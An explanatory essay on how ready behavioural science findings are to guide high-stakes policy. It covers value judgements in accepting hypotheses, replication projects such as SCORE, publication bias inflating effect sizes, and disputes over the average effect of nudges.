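# When behavioural research is ready to guide high-stakes policy

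## What it means for a behavioural finding to be ready for policy

Behavioural science studies how people decide and act. It includes much of psychology and parts of economics, sociology and political science, and governments use it to write tax letters, design organ-donor schemes and plan public health campaigns. A behavioural finding is a claim, based on data, about how people act or respond to something. It is ready for policy to the degree that it has passed the tests needed before a decision may be based on it. Researchers disagree about which tests those are and how many a finding must pass when the decision is urgent.

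The disagreement sharpened early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020, *Using social and behavioural science to support COVID-19 pandemic response* (Van Bavel et al., 2020) offered governments advice from research on threat, social norms, leadership, science communication and stress. A second group, led by Hans IJzerman and Andrew Przybylski, replied that much of this evidence was not ready for life-and-death decisions, and proposed a nine-step scale of Evidence Readiness Levels modelled on NASA's scale for technology. The head of a team that does behavioural research for governments objected, in *On the alleged unsuitability of behavioural science for fighting COVID-19*, that policymakers in a crisis cannot postpone decisions the way NASA can postpone a launch.

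There is no generally agreed standard for how well tested a behavioural finding must be before it guides policy, as Ruggeri, Stock and colleagues (2023) noted in *A synthesis of evidence for policy from behavioural science during COVID-19*, a later check of the 2020 advice. Recommendations often reach governments ad hoc, or through personal ties between researchers and officials.

### Three judgements in one word

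Calling a finding "ready" involves three separate judgements: whether it is true of the people studied, whether it will hold where somebody means to use it, and whether it is good enough to act on, given what is at stake. A finding can pass one of these tests and fail another. A real effect among American undergraduates may not occur among Italian pensioners, and a finding that would probably hold in both groups may still be too uncertain to justify closing schools.

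A finding can have some evidence behind it and still be uncertain in a new setting or too risky to act on, as an episode from March 2020 shows. The United Kingdom was holding off from strict social distancing, and Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, had reportedly raised the worry of "behavioural fatigue", the idea that the public's commitment to restrictions would fade with time. *How the Pandemic Has Tested Behavioral Science* (Nautilus, 2020) reports that about 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter doubting the quality of the evidence behind the government's decision. The article acknowledges some evidence for fatigue, but it was far less clear whether the idea would hold for a whole country facing a new virus. Anne-Lise Sibony, who studies law and behavioural science, asked why fatigue had been singled out when better-documented tendencies might have strengthened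 it or cancelled it. If the idea was wrong, acting on it meant delaying distancing while the infection spread. An official choosing dates for a recycling campaign could have relied on the same idea and done little harm.

The philosophical argument for treating action as a separate judgement is much older than the pandemic. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, started from the premise that nobody ever completely verifies a scientific hypothesis. Accepting one therefore means deciding that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much more confidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgements in accepting hypotheses.

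Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should say how probable a hypothesis is and leave this judgement about whether to accept it to others. For example, the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus doesn't specify whether the vaccine is for children or pet monkeys, and the same probability might be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children.

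Jeffrey's other example illustrates this with numbers. Someone who wants to skate thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break. If falling in would be as bad as an afternoon's skating would be good, weighting each outcome by its odds gives 4 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 3. This is better than the zero for staying ashore, so it is rational to skate. If falling in were ten times as bad, the result would be 4 × 1 − 1 × 10 = −6, and the skater should stay ashore, even though the evidence about the ice is the same.

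Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 80% already means accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 80%. His argument has some force, but policymakers don't need to settle the dispute. On either view, nobody can judge whether a finding is good enough without specifying the action it would guide and the harm an error would cause. A researcher who calls a finding policy-ready without saying which policy has either skipped this step or made the judgement for other people without telling them.

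### What makes a decision high-stakes, and what makes it urgent

Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2002), in *High Stakes Decision Making*, defined a high-stakes decision as one that could bring a large financial or emotional loss and is hard to reverse. They were thinking mainly of individuals, such as a riverside householder deciding whether to buy flood insurance, but they believed that most of the lessons also apply to governments.

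Public policy usually affects far more people than a trial does, so even a rare harm can affect many people. Suppose a measure harms one person in a thousand. In a trial with 2,000 participants, that means about two people, whom the researchers may well miss, but in a country of 50 million it means 50,000. Reversibility matters just as much, because a health ministry can quickly take down a bad poster but cannot give children back a lost term of school. Waste also matters because, as Forscher, Vazire and Anvari point out in *To create social good, psychology needs credible evidence*, policymakers have limited money, staff, attention and time, so a useless programme can crowd out a useful one even if it hurts nobody directly.

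A decision is urgent when delay itself does harm, and not every high-stakes decision is urgent. The rules for a national pension scheme are high-stakes, but a government can usually take another year over them. Advice to the public during an epidemic cannot wait for a year-long trial. In *A quick guide to post-normal science*, Funtowicz (2021) calls problems "post-normal" when the facts are uncertain, values are in dispute, the stakes are high and the decision is urgent. His examples include COVID-19 and rising sea levels. When a decision is both high-stakes and urgent, there is more reason to demand evidence but less time to collect it.

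### The basic measures of evidence

In an invented example, a city wants more residents to get a flu vaccination. It takes 2,000 of them and randomly chooses 1,000 to receive a reminder letter. This is a randomised trial. The two groups differ at the start only by luck, so any later gap in vaccination rates that is too large to be explained by luck is due to the letter. The city counts vaccinations in clinic records, so the trial is also a field study, which measures real behaviour in the setting where it matters. A questionnaire might have overstated how many residents would get vaccinated. Perhaps 70% would have said they intended to go, and only half of those would have turned up.

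The effect size is how large a difference or association is, as opposed to whether it is distinguishable from zero. If 55% of people who get a letter have the vaccination, compared with 50% of those who don't, the effect size is five percentage points.

When an outcome is a score, researchers often divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. The result is the standardised difference, d. If a message lifts average trust in doctors from 50 to 53 on a scale with a standard deviation of 15, then d = 3/15 = 0.2, a modest shift. If the scores follow a bell curve and one person is picked at random from each group, the person who saw the message will have the higher score about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the message had no effect.

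Researchers usually measure the association between two quantities, such as trust and mask-wearing, with the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of variance the two have in common. At r = 0.4 they share only 16%, which leaves 84% of the variation in one quantity unaccounted for by the other. At r = 0.1 they share 1%.

Any such estimate comes from one sample, and another sample would have given a different number. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 of every 100 studies. For the city's five-point estimate, the interval runs from about 0.6 to 9.4 points. With only 100 people in each group, the same estimate would have had an interval from about −9 to 19 points, so the letter could have been very effective or could have discouraged people.

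When a 95% confidence interval excludes zero, researchers call the result significant at the 5% level. This means accepting a one-in-twenty risk of reporting an effect when there is none. The 5% threshold is a convention, and a textbook that Rudner quotes says there is "nothing sacred" about it.

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the letter truly adds five points, a trial with 1,000 people in each group has about 61% power. A trial with 100 in each group has about 11%, so it would fail to detect the effect nearly nine times in ten. The city would need roughly 1,560 people in each group to reach 80%, a common target.

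A replication is a new test of the same claim with independent data, such as sending the same letter to another 1,000 residents and comparing them with 1,000 others who don't receive it. Replications matter more because of publication bias, which means that positive results are published more often than null results. If twenty cities test a letter that has no effect, on average one will find a significant difference by chance. If only that city publishes, the only study in the literature will wrongly suggest that the letter works.

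Publication bias also inflates real effects. In a trial with 100 people per group, only a difference of about 14 percentage points or more is statistically significant. If the true effect is five points, every significant positive result that is published will report an effect at least about 2.8 times as large.

Meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. If a trial with 1,000 people per group finds an effect of 5 points and a trial with 100 per group finds 14, the larger trial gets about ten times the weight, so the pooled estimate is 5.8, compared with a simple average of 9.5. But a meta-analyst can pool only the studies that can be found. Statistical corrections can reduce the bias from missing studies, but none removes it completely.

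Heterogeneity is variation in an effect between populations, settings or versions of a treatment, beyond what chance produces. The letter might add eight points in a town with a clinic on the high street and two points in a town where the nearest clinic is an hour away. The average would still be five points, which doesn't match the effect in either town.

### Six weaknesses and the criteria that answer them

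IJzerman and his co-authors listed six weaknesses in the research behind behavioural advice. They took most of their examples from social and personality psychology, where most of them had trained. Three criteria together address these weaknesses: replication, a stable effect size, and transfer, meaning that an effect found for one population, setting or outcome also holds for another.

1. Samples are narrow. The participants are mainly students in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, most often the United States. What answers this is transfer, through a test among the people who will live under the policy.
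2. Estimates are imprecise, and some barely rule out a trivially small effect even in controlled conditions. A stable effect size is the remedy: samples large enough that the low end of the confidence interval would still be worth the cost.
3. Experimenters use few stimuli, perhaps one wording or one scenario, and then speak about messages in general. Forscher and colleagues cite a project in which fifteen research teams designed their own studies of the same five questions. The effects differed so widely, in direction as well as size, that a conclusion from any single design looks doubtful. Here an effect has to transfer across versions of the treatment.
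4. Measures often lack validation, meaning evidence that a scale captures what its name promises, and researchers seldom link them to behaviour. Implicit-bias training is a costly example. Nautilus describes a 2019 meta-analysis in which some interventions lowered scores on tests of implicit bias and did little to change what people did. The criterion is transfer to the outcome the policy is for, and a field study is the most direct test of it.
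5. Independent replications are rare, even under ideal circumstances. The answer is to do them.
6. Researchers neglect context: the culture, history, politics and institutions that can strengthen an effect or wipe it out. This again is a matter of transfer, and it calls for trials in the intended setting, with the help of people who know it.

Four of the six fall under transfer. A laboratory could repeat its own experiment ten times, with fresh students and the same questionnaire, without making progress on any of those four. Replication and measurement of the effect's size bear mainly on whether a finding is true. None of the six addresses, or could address, whether a finding is good enough to act on, because that depends on the stakes of the decision, and the same study may inform many decisions.

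All these criteria also assume that what was studied stays much the same between the research and the decision, but people's habits and fears can shift within a single crisis. AI models are the extreme case, since a developer may alter or replace a model before researchers publish their study of it.

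## Whether the finding has been replicated

If a behavioural finding is true, other researchers should be able to test it on new data and get a similar result. In the early 2010s the psychologist Brian Nosek and his colleagues tried this with 100 psychology papers and matched the original results only 39% of the time, as The New York Times (2026) recounts. A far larger project, SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), began in 2019 and grew to include 865 researchers, who published their main results in *Nature* in April 2026. It had funding from DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense. Adam Russell, the DARPA manager who proposed it, imagined a kind of credit score for science that people could use to judge which findings were solid enough to base a policy on.

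### How researchers carry out a replication

A paper can contain dozens of claims, and researchers who choose freely which to replicate may pick the ones they already doubt. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, started from a random sample of 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. Selection after that was not random, because each paper needed a team with the right skills and enough money. The researchers started work on 198 papers and finished 164, which supplied 274 claims. Psychology made up about a quarter of the eligible papers and more than a third of the finished ones. All the claims were positive results, so the study's figures don't apply to studies that found no effect.

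Next, the team fixes the protocol: who takes part, what they see, what the team measures and how it will analyse the data. SCORE's teams used the original materials where they could. They sent their designs to independent reviewers, and to at least one of the original authors if any agreed to look. Then they preregistered the designs, meaning they filed them before doing the research. Without a filed plan, a team that dislikes its first result can try other analyses until one gives a result it prefers.

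A replication doesn't always need new participants. For 66 of the 164 papers, the researchers used existing data that the original authors had not used. The success rate was similar, at 51% with existing data and 48% with newly collected data.

The team then sets the study's power by choosing a sample size. The median power in SCORE was 99.6%, but this was the power to detect an effect as large as the one originally reported, and the real effect may be much smaller. Where Tyner and colleagues could express the results as correlations, the median sample was 545 in the replications and 206 in the original studies. By the usual formula for a simple correlation, a sample of 545 is almost certain to detect a correlation of 0.25 but will miss one of 0.10 about one time in three.

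Last, somebody has to judge whether the replication succeeded. The most common criterion is a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original.

### What SCORE found

By that criterion, 49.3% of the papers replicated, with a 95% confidence interval from 43.8% to 54.7%. This figure gives each paper the same weight however many of its claims the researchers tested. If every claim counts separately, the rate is 55.1%.

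In 40.4% of papers the replication showed no significant effect, and in 9.7% it showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The second figure is surprisingly high, because if an effect doesn't exist, chance produces a significant result in the wrong direction only about 2.5% of the time. Chance therefore can't account for most of these reversals. Some effects may really have run the other way in the new samples, or some of the original or replication designs may have been biased.

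Rates varied between disciplines, from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education. But education had only 13 papers, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance. A minister therefore has no good reason to trust a finding more because it comes from an economist rather than a psychologist.

The effects were also smaller in the replications. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, so the shared variance fell from about 6% to about 1%. Four papers in five had a smaller effect in the replication than in the original study. Some decline was inevitable, because a sample made up only of positive results contains many that were inflated by chance.

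### Four ways to judge success

Tyner and colleagues judged the same replications by thirteen criteria, including statistical significance. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the criterion.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A study of 206 people finds a correlation of 0.25 between trust in doctors and mask-wearing, and a replication with 545 people finds a correlation of 0.07. The table applies four of the criteria to these studies.

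| Criterion | The finding replicates if... | Success rate in SCORE | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | the old and new data together show a significant effect in the original direction | 74.8% | Success: the pooled correlation is 0.12, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.19 |
| Small telescopes | the new effect is not significantly smaller than one the original study had a 33% chance of detecting | about 69% | Success: that benchmark is about 0.11, and 0.07 is not significantly below it |
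| Statistical significance | the new data alone show a significant effect with the original pattern | 49.3% | Failure: the new interval runs from −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Original effect in the new interval | the original estimate lies inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | 28.6% | Failure: 0.25 lies well above 0.15 |

Meta-analysis gives the highest replication rate because it includes the original study, which was positive. In the example, the original result is strong enough that pooling it with a weak replication still gives a significant result. Pooling them would be reasonable if journals published everything, but the SCORE researchers estimated that 89.6% of all 3,066 claims in 200 papers were significant, which is hard to explain unless many null results were never published. Tyner and colleagues accept that pooling may be useful only where it is safe to assume that results were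 not selected in this way.

The small-telescopes and significance criteria differ mainly in where they place the burden of proof. A replication fails the small-telescopes criterion only if it shows that the effect is too small for the original study to have detected reliably, so a replication with few participants tends to count as a success by default. The same replication tends to count as a failure under the significance criterion, because it must show that there is an effect.

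The criterion in the last row is oddly strict, because it can fail a finding that most people would say had replicated rather well. If the replication had 10,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.20, its interval would run from about 0.18 to 0.22. The original correlation of 0.25 would lie outside that interval, so the finding would fail. It would also fail if the replication found a much larger effect than the original.

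No criterion is best for every purpose, and saying that a finding replicated means little without naming the criterion. When SCORE's teams gave their own opinion on whether a finding had replicated, their answers had a correlation of 0.98 with the significance criterion. For policy, it seems safest to judge the new data on their own, because the original study is the one in doubt. An official who needs a fairly exact effect, for example to work out how many hospital beds a campaign will save, should also compare the original and new estimates.

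### Checking the original data again

Researchers can also test a finding without collecting new data. A reproducibility check repeats the original analysis on the original data, while a robustness check applies other reasonable analyses to the same data. In a robustness check of a city's trial of a vaccination letter, for instance, one analyst might leave out residents who moved away during the trial and another might keep them in.

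Reproducing a published result is often harder than it should be. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 papers and found shared data for only 144. They tested 143 papers, rebuilding the data for some of them from other sources. They reproduced 53.6% precisely and 73.5% at least approximately (within 15% of the original numbers, or within 0.05 for p-values).

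When the original authors had supplied both data and code, 91% of papers were at least approximately reproducible, compared with 38% when the analysts had to reconstruct the dataset from public sources. These figures come from *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), a summary by the Center for Open Science, the non-profit that coordinated this work. Some of the failures with reconstructed datasets may be due to the reconstruction, since a paper rarely describes every step of preparing the data.

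In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel and colleagues (2026) took one claim from each of 100 studies and had at least five independent analysts reanalyse the data for each. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original result, and 57% came within 0.2. Conclusions matched more often, with 74% of the reanalyses reaching the same conclusion as the original, 24% proving inconclusive or showing no effect, and 2% finding the opposite effect. So using a different analyst usually doesn't change the direction of a finding but can easily change its size.

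These checks are no substitute for a replication, because a result can be a fluke even if the analysis has no mistakes. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues compared the project's measures of credibility and found only weak relations between them, as the Center for Open Science reports. But reanalysis requires no new participants and can expose a coding error before a government acts on the result.

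### Predicting which findings will replicate

DARPA had hoped to avoid most of the work of replicating studies by having people or machines predict which findings would replicate. If the predictions were accurate, officials could have an answer without waiting for new data.

People have been moderately good at predicting whether published findings would replicate. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, report forecasts for 3,000 papers by two methods. In Replication Markets, participants traded assets that paid out according to replication results, and the researchers read the market price as a probability. In repliCATS, groups discussed each claim and gave estimates, which the researchers combined mathematically. Checked against 37 replications, the markets classified 73% of claims correctly and the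 discussion groups 68%.

SCORE's automated systems did worse. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) found in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that these systems could not tell replicable claims from the rest.

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* describes better but uneven results from a public competition that opened in 2025. The organisers scored each team by the average squared gap between its forecasts and the outcomes, counting a successful replication as 1 and a failed one as 0. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. No team beat 0.25 in the first round, all fifteen did in the second, and eight of fifteen did in the third.

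Unlike those in earlier rounds, the 41 claims in the last round came from a separate project on health behaviour. With so few claims, the drop may be partly luck. Even so, 61% of the fifth that the teams favoured most replicated, compared with 29% of the fifth they favoured least. The teams had also seen slightly more than half of the claims replicate in earlier rounds and may have expected the same again, but only 46% did. A government that used such a system on a new kind of research would run the same risk.

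Predicting whether a finding will replicate, rather than running the replication, is most tempting in a crisis. For *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), researchers collected judgements on whether 100 claims from papers about the pandemic would replicate, with rapid policy decisions in mind. They concluded that nobody yet knows well enough who the right forecasters are or how to elicit their judgements. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and results, with a wide interval from 0.07 to 0.69. They consider an actual replication much more informative.

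Forecasts may be more useful for deciding what to replicate first. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues tested a market designed for that purpose in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. A forecaster who is wrong three times in ten can still help to spend a replication budget sensibly, but such forecasts are a poor basis for high-stakes decisions such as closing schools.

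### How much one replication should change a policymaker's mind

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a single replication should shift the probability that a finding is true. Suppose that half of 2,000 findings are true, so that each has a prior probability of 0.5, which is a reasonable starting point given SCORE's results. Suppose also that a replication has 90% power when the finding is true. When the finding is false, the replication has a 2.5% chance of giving a significant result in the same direction as the original, which is half of the usual 5% because false positives are split evenly between the two directions.

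Of the 1,000 true findings, 900 replicate, as do 25 of the 1,000 false ones. A finding that replicates is therefore true with probability 900/925, or about 0.97. The other 100 true findings and 975 false ones fail to replicate, so a finding that fails is true with probability 100/1,075, or about 0.09. On these assumptions, the result of a single replication attempt is nearly enough to establish whether a finding is true.

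These assumptions are generous, though. Suppose the replicators want the finding to succeed, and by trying extra analyses they turn a fifth of their failures into successes. Then 920 true findings and 220 false ones "replicate", and the probability that a finding is true after a successful replication drops to 0.81. The probability after a failed replication stays at about 0.09, because the bias removes a fifth of the failures from both the true and the false findings. Officials should therefore be most careful about who ran a replication when it succeeded.

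A failed replication is weak evidence against a finding if the true effect is smaller than the replication was designed to detect. To have 90% power for a correlation of 0.25, a team needs about 164 people. If the true correlation is 0.10, like the median in SCORE's replications, the same sample gives only about 25% power. About 750 of the 1,000 true findings would then fail to replicate, along with 975 of the 1,000 false ones, so a failure lowers the probability that a finding is true only from 0.5 to about 0.43. The team would need roughly 1,050 people to have 90% power for the smaller correlation.

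The probability that a replicated finding is true also depends on how likely it was to be true before the replication. If only one finding in ten is true, as might be the case for surprising claims, one successful replication under the original assumptions raises the probability to 0.80, and a second independent success raises it above 0.99. The second success adds much less if both teams share the same bias.

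### What a failed replication does not show

Even a high-powered replication can miss a real effect by chance. The team may also make mistakes carrying out the protocol, or test a different claim than the original study did without realising it.

Tyner and colleagues give the example of an American study from 2009 that used President Obama as a stimulus. Someone repeating it now could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. Obama is the wrong choice if the claim is about how people react to a sitting president, because he left office in 2017, but he is the only choice if the claim is about Obama himself. Replicators have to decide which features of the original mattered, and they can get this wrong even when they copy the procedure faithfully. If the original stimulus was an AI model that has since been retired, they may not be able to use it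 again.

It is easy to blame a failed replication on a difference between the two studies, because there always is one. That explanation is worth considering if the original researchers can name the condition the effect depends on and then show that the effect returns when the condition is met. Until they do, either the effect was never there or it depends on something nobody has identified, and in both cases it would be rash to build a national programme on it.

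### Whether better methods raise the success rate

SCORE covers papers published up to 2018. Many journals have since tightened their rules on sharing data and code, and the Center for Open Science suggests that newer research may hold up better.

*High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, published by Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023, seemed to prove the claim in its title. Four laboratories produced 16 new findings using large samples, preregistration and open methods, then tried to replicate their own findings and one another's. The paper reported that 86% of the attempts succeeded. When one laboratory repeated another's study, the effects were on average 97% as large as the original ones.

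The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer raised concerns about it. The editors concluded that the authors had misstated what the project was designed to test. The authors had also not preregistered the analyses behind the claim in the title, although they said in the paper that they had, and they had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. Nosek, one of SCORE's leaders, was among the authors, so even experts in these methods can fail to follow them.

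The retraction removed the most direct evidence that large samples and preregistration bring high replicability. There are still good statistical reasons to want both, but a ministry shouldn't treat a preregistered study as though somebody had already replicated it.

### What to require before a high-stakes use

Policymakers can reasonably require at least one replication before making an irreversible decision that depends on a finding. The replicating team should have no stake in the result. It should preregister its analysis and its criterion for success, and assess the new data separately from the old. Its sample should be large enough to detect the smallest effect that would justify the policy, which is a tougher standard than high power to detect the effect originally reported. For a surprising claim, two such replications are better than one. The original researchers should also share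 their data and code for reanalysis unless privacy or the law prevents it.

A finding that meets all these conditions can still mislead. Tyner and colleagues point out that an original study and its replication may share a faulty measure or a confound, another factor that produces the apparent effect. If two trials of a flu letter both relied on residents' own reports, they could show similar increases in vaccinations that never appeared in the clinic records. Even if the increase were real, the city would still need to know whether it was large enough to be worth the cost and whether the letter would work on people outside the trials.

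## Whether the size of the effect is stable

Whether a city's reminder letter is worth its cost depends on how many extra vaccinations it brings. If each letter costs 0.50 and vaccination rises by 8.7 percentage points, 1,000 letters cost 500 and bring 87 extra vaccinations, at about 5.75 each. If vaccination rises by only 1.4 points, the same 500 brings 14 extra vaccinations, at about 36 each. A large enough trial would find a statistically significant effect in both cases.

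The size of an effect can also determine which of two measures is better. Suppose a phone call costs 3 and raises the vaccination rate by 10 percentage points, so that each extra vaccination costs 30. Per extra vaccination, the letter is much cheaper than the call if it adds 8.7 points, but more expensive if it adds 1.4. Officials often want this kind of figure. Soon (2017) wrote *Response to Applying behavioural science to government policy* from inside the Behavioural Insights Team, which began as a unit of the British government. He observed that the financial impact often persuades politicians, but advised caution because any error in the effect size carries over into the financial estimate.

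An effect size is stable if it stays roughly the same when researchers use larger samples, include unpublished studies and measure the effect again later. Published estimates often shrink in all three cases.

### How selection inflates an estimate

Suppose a message truly raises trust in doctors by d = 0.2, and many teams each test it with 50 people per group. The standard error, which measures how much estimates typically differ from the true effect by chance, is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2. An estimate is significant at the 5% level only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.39, from zero.

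About 17% of the teams will, by chance, find an effect above 0.39, and their estimates will average about 0.5. If journals publish only those results, readers will see an effect two and a half times its real size, even though no team has cheated or made a mistake. A simple meta-analysis of 100 such papers would not correct the error. It would give 0.50, with a narrow confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.54 that excludes the real effect. If journals also published one in ten of the other results, the average published estimate would still be 0.38.

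Large samples remove most of the problem. With 500 people per group, the threshold drops to 0.12, 89% of the teams pass it, and those teams' estimates average 0.21.

Much of the selection happens before researchers submit anything to a journal. Soon cites a 2014 study by Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, who traced 221 social science studies and found that only 10 of 48 null results had been published. Researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null ones. This selection probably helps explain why effects shrank in SCORE's replications.

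### Nudges in journals and in government

The clearest case in policy research is nudges. A nudge is a small change in how choices are presented, such as a simpler letter or a reminder, that forbids nothing and leaves financial incentives roughly unchanged. More than 200 government teams worldwide design nudges.

For *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos had access to every trial run by two of the largest American nudge teams, including those that nobody had written up for a journal. In 126 randomised trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised take-up of the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points. In a sample of similar trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points.

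The government trials were much larger than the journal trials, with a median of 10,006 people per nudge compared with 484, according to the working paper of the same study (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020). The typical journal trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 percentage points or more, compared with 0.8 points for the typical government trial. Among the journal trials, those least able to detect small effects reported the largest effects, which is the pattern that selection produces. The government trials showed no clear sign of this pattern. The most sensitive journal trials found effects of around one point, close to the government average.

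Selective publication may not explain the whole gap, because the nudges also differed. Academics more often approached people in person, while government teams mostly rewrote letters and emails and said that institutional constraints kept them further from the design they wanted. The working paper concluded that selective publication could account for the full gap, but the published version attributes about 70% of the gap to it and most of the rest to the kinds of nudge. For a city planning to send letters, the government figure is the better guide because it is less affected by selective publication and comes from more similar nudges.

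Some of the journal results were also invalid. In *Meaningless Means #2*, on their blog Data Colada, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2022) examined the studies with the largest effects and found that the top three all came from one experiment with bananas in a Swedish supermarket. Telling shoppers that organic bananas cost no more than other brands had apparently raised the organic share of sales from 25% to 76%. But the researchers had compared those sales with the previous week's, without a randomly assigned control group. DellaVigna and Linos rechecked their data, dropped the problematic studies and got a new average of 6.4 points, which is still more than four times the government figure.

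### The dispute over the average nudge

In 2022, Mertens and colleagues published a much larger meta-analysis, which pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average of d = 0.43. They noticed signs of publication bias and estimated that the average would be 0.31 if the bias was moderate and 0.08 if it was severe, but they put forward the unadjusted 0.43.

Two groups reanalysed the same data and found much smaller average effects. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) averaged over many statistical models of publication bias, giving more weight to those that predicted the data best. The corrected average was 0.04, with an interval from 0 to 0.14. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) tried three other corrections, which gave −0.01, 0.07 and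 0.08.

In Maier and colleagues' main analysis, the data were about equally likely whether the average effect of nudges was zero or not, although the paper's title is easy to misread as saying that nudges don't work. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.11 and the odds moved to about three to one in favour of some effect. The evidence against an effect was strong only for some groups of nudges, such as those that just give people information, where the data were 34 times as likely if the average was zero. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as the order of the options or what happens if a person does nothing, the evidence was inconclusive.

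Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn replied that neither average, 0.43 or 0.04, means anything. In *Meaningless Means #1* (2022) they looked up the largest and smallest effects on food choices in the Mertens data. The largest, d = 3.08, came from a cafeteria study in which customers who received 50% more pasta ate more of it. The scientist behind that study told them it had involved no nudging. The smallest, −0.24, came from an online survey in which people chose from an imaginary menu with the vegetarian dishes in a separate section. The average of the two effects is 1.42, which doesn't help someone designing a menu or a cafeteria.

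They are right that an average over such different things can't predict what one letter will do, but the corrections can still help a policymaker. An official choosing a nudge usually starts from a published result, and if the literature has a severe selection problem, the effect it reports is probably too large as well.

Reanalyses from 2025 and 2026 haven't settled the argument:

- Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) traces the near-zero averages to an assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. On that assumption, the many positive results imply a similar number of negative ones that nobody published. If most nudges instead have small positive effects and a few have large ones, little need be missing. Looking only at positive results, the blog estimates a corrected average of 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60.
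- *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) separates selective publication from p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one is significant. It estimates that p-hacking offset 54% of the bias from selective publication. This sounds odd, but p-hacking can push modest estimates just over the threshold, so that journals publish them alongside the lucky, very large ones.
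- *A frequentist local false discovery rate* (2025) considers only the significant results, which avoids guessing how many studies are missing. Among the weakest results that its method still accepts as discoveries, it estimates that about 32% are false.
- Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a meta-analysis of 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies. It found a small positive average that was indistinguishable from zero after correction, and no reliable way to tell in advance which nudges would work.

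The estimate of 0.37 needs particular care, because nobody knows beforehand whether a new nudge will have a positive effect. If true effects followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, half of all nudges would backfire, yet the positive half would still average 0.4. A city can use an average of successful nudges only if it has some way to tell in advance which nudges will succeed.

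The average would be more useful if it answered a narrower question. Behavioral Scientist's *Making Sense of the “Do Nudges Work?” Debate* suggests a meta-analysis of how default options affect meat consumption, for example. A narrower question doesn't guarantee a more favourable result, however. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) studied only behavioural interventions against climate change that offered no incentives, and the title of their report begins *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

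### Megastudies and expert forecasts

Nudges are hard to compare across papers because the people, the outcomes and the length of the trials differ. A megastudy avoids this problem by testing many interventions at the same time, on one population and with one outcome. The best-known example, *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman et al., 2021), tested 54 four-week programmes to encourage exercise, which thirty scientists designed in small teams. The researchers randomly assigned 61,293 members of an American gym chain to the programmes and counted their gym visits.

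About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly gym visits, by between 9% and 27%. The most successful one gave people a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout. The paper reports all the programmes together, so an official can see the whole range of results, including the failures.

Picking the winner of a megastudy brings back a milder form of selection. If 54 programmes all had the same effect, the one with the best result would still appear about 2.3 standard errors better than the average by luck. A government that wants to adopt the winner should shrink its estimated effect towards the average or test the programme again on new people.

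Expert opinion is a poor substitute for such a test. Milkman and colleagues asked outside judges to predict which programmes would be most effective, and the judges failed. Forecasters do little better with the overall size of effects. DellaVigna and Linos asked researchers and others to guess the average effect in the government trials before seeing the results. The median guess was 4 points, nearly three times the actual average of 1.4. People who ran nudges for a living were much closer, with a median of 1.95, probably because they had seen the failures as well as the published studies.

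### Correcting a published estimate

When a policymaker has only published studies, the simplest correction is to discount their effects by a known ratio. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* notes that effects in earlier large replication projects were about half their original size on average. Halving the published effect of nudges would reduce it from 8.7 points to about 4.4, which is still three times what the government trials found.

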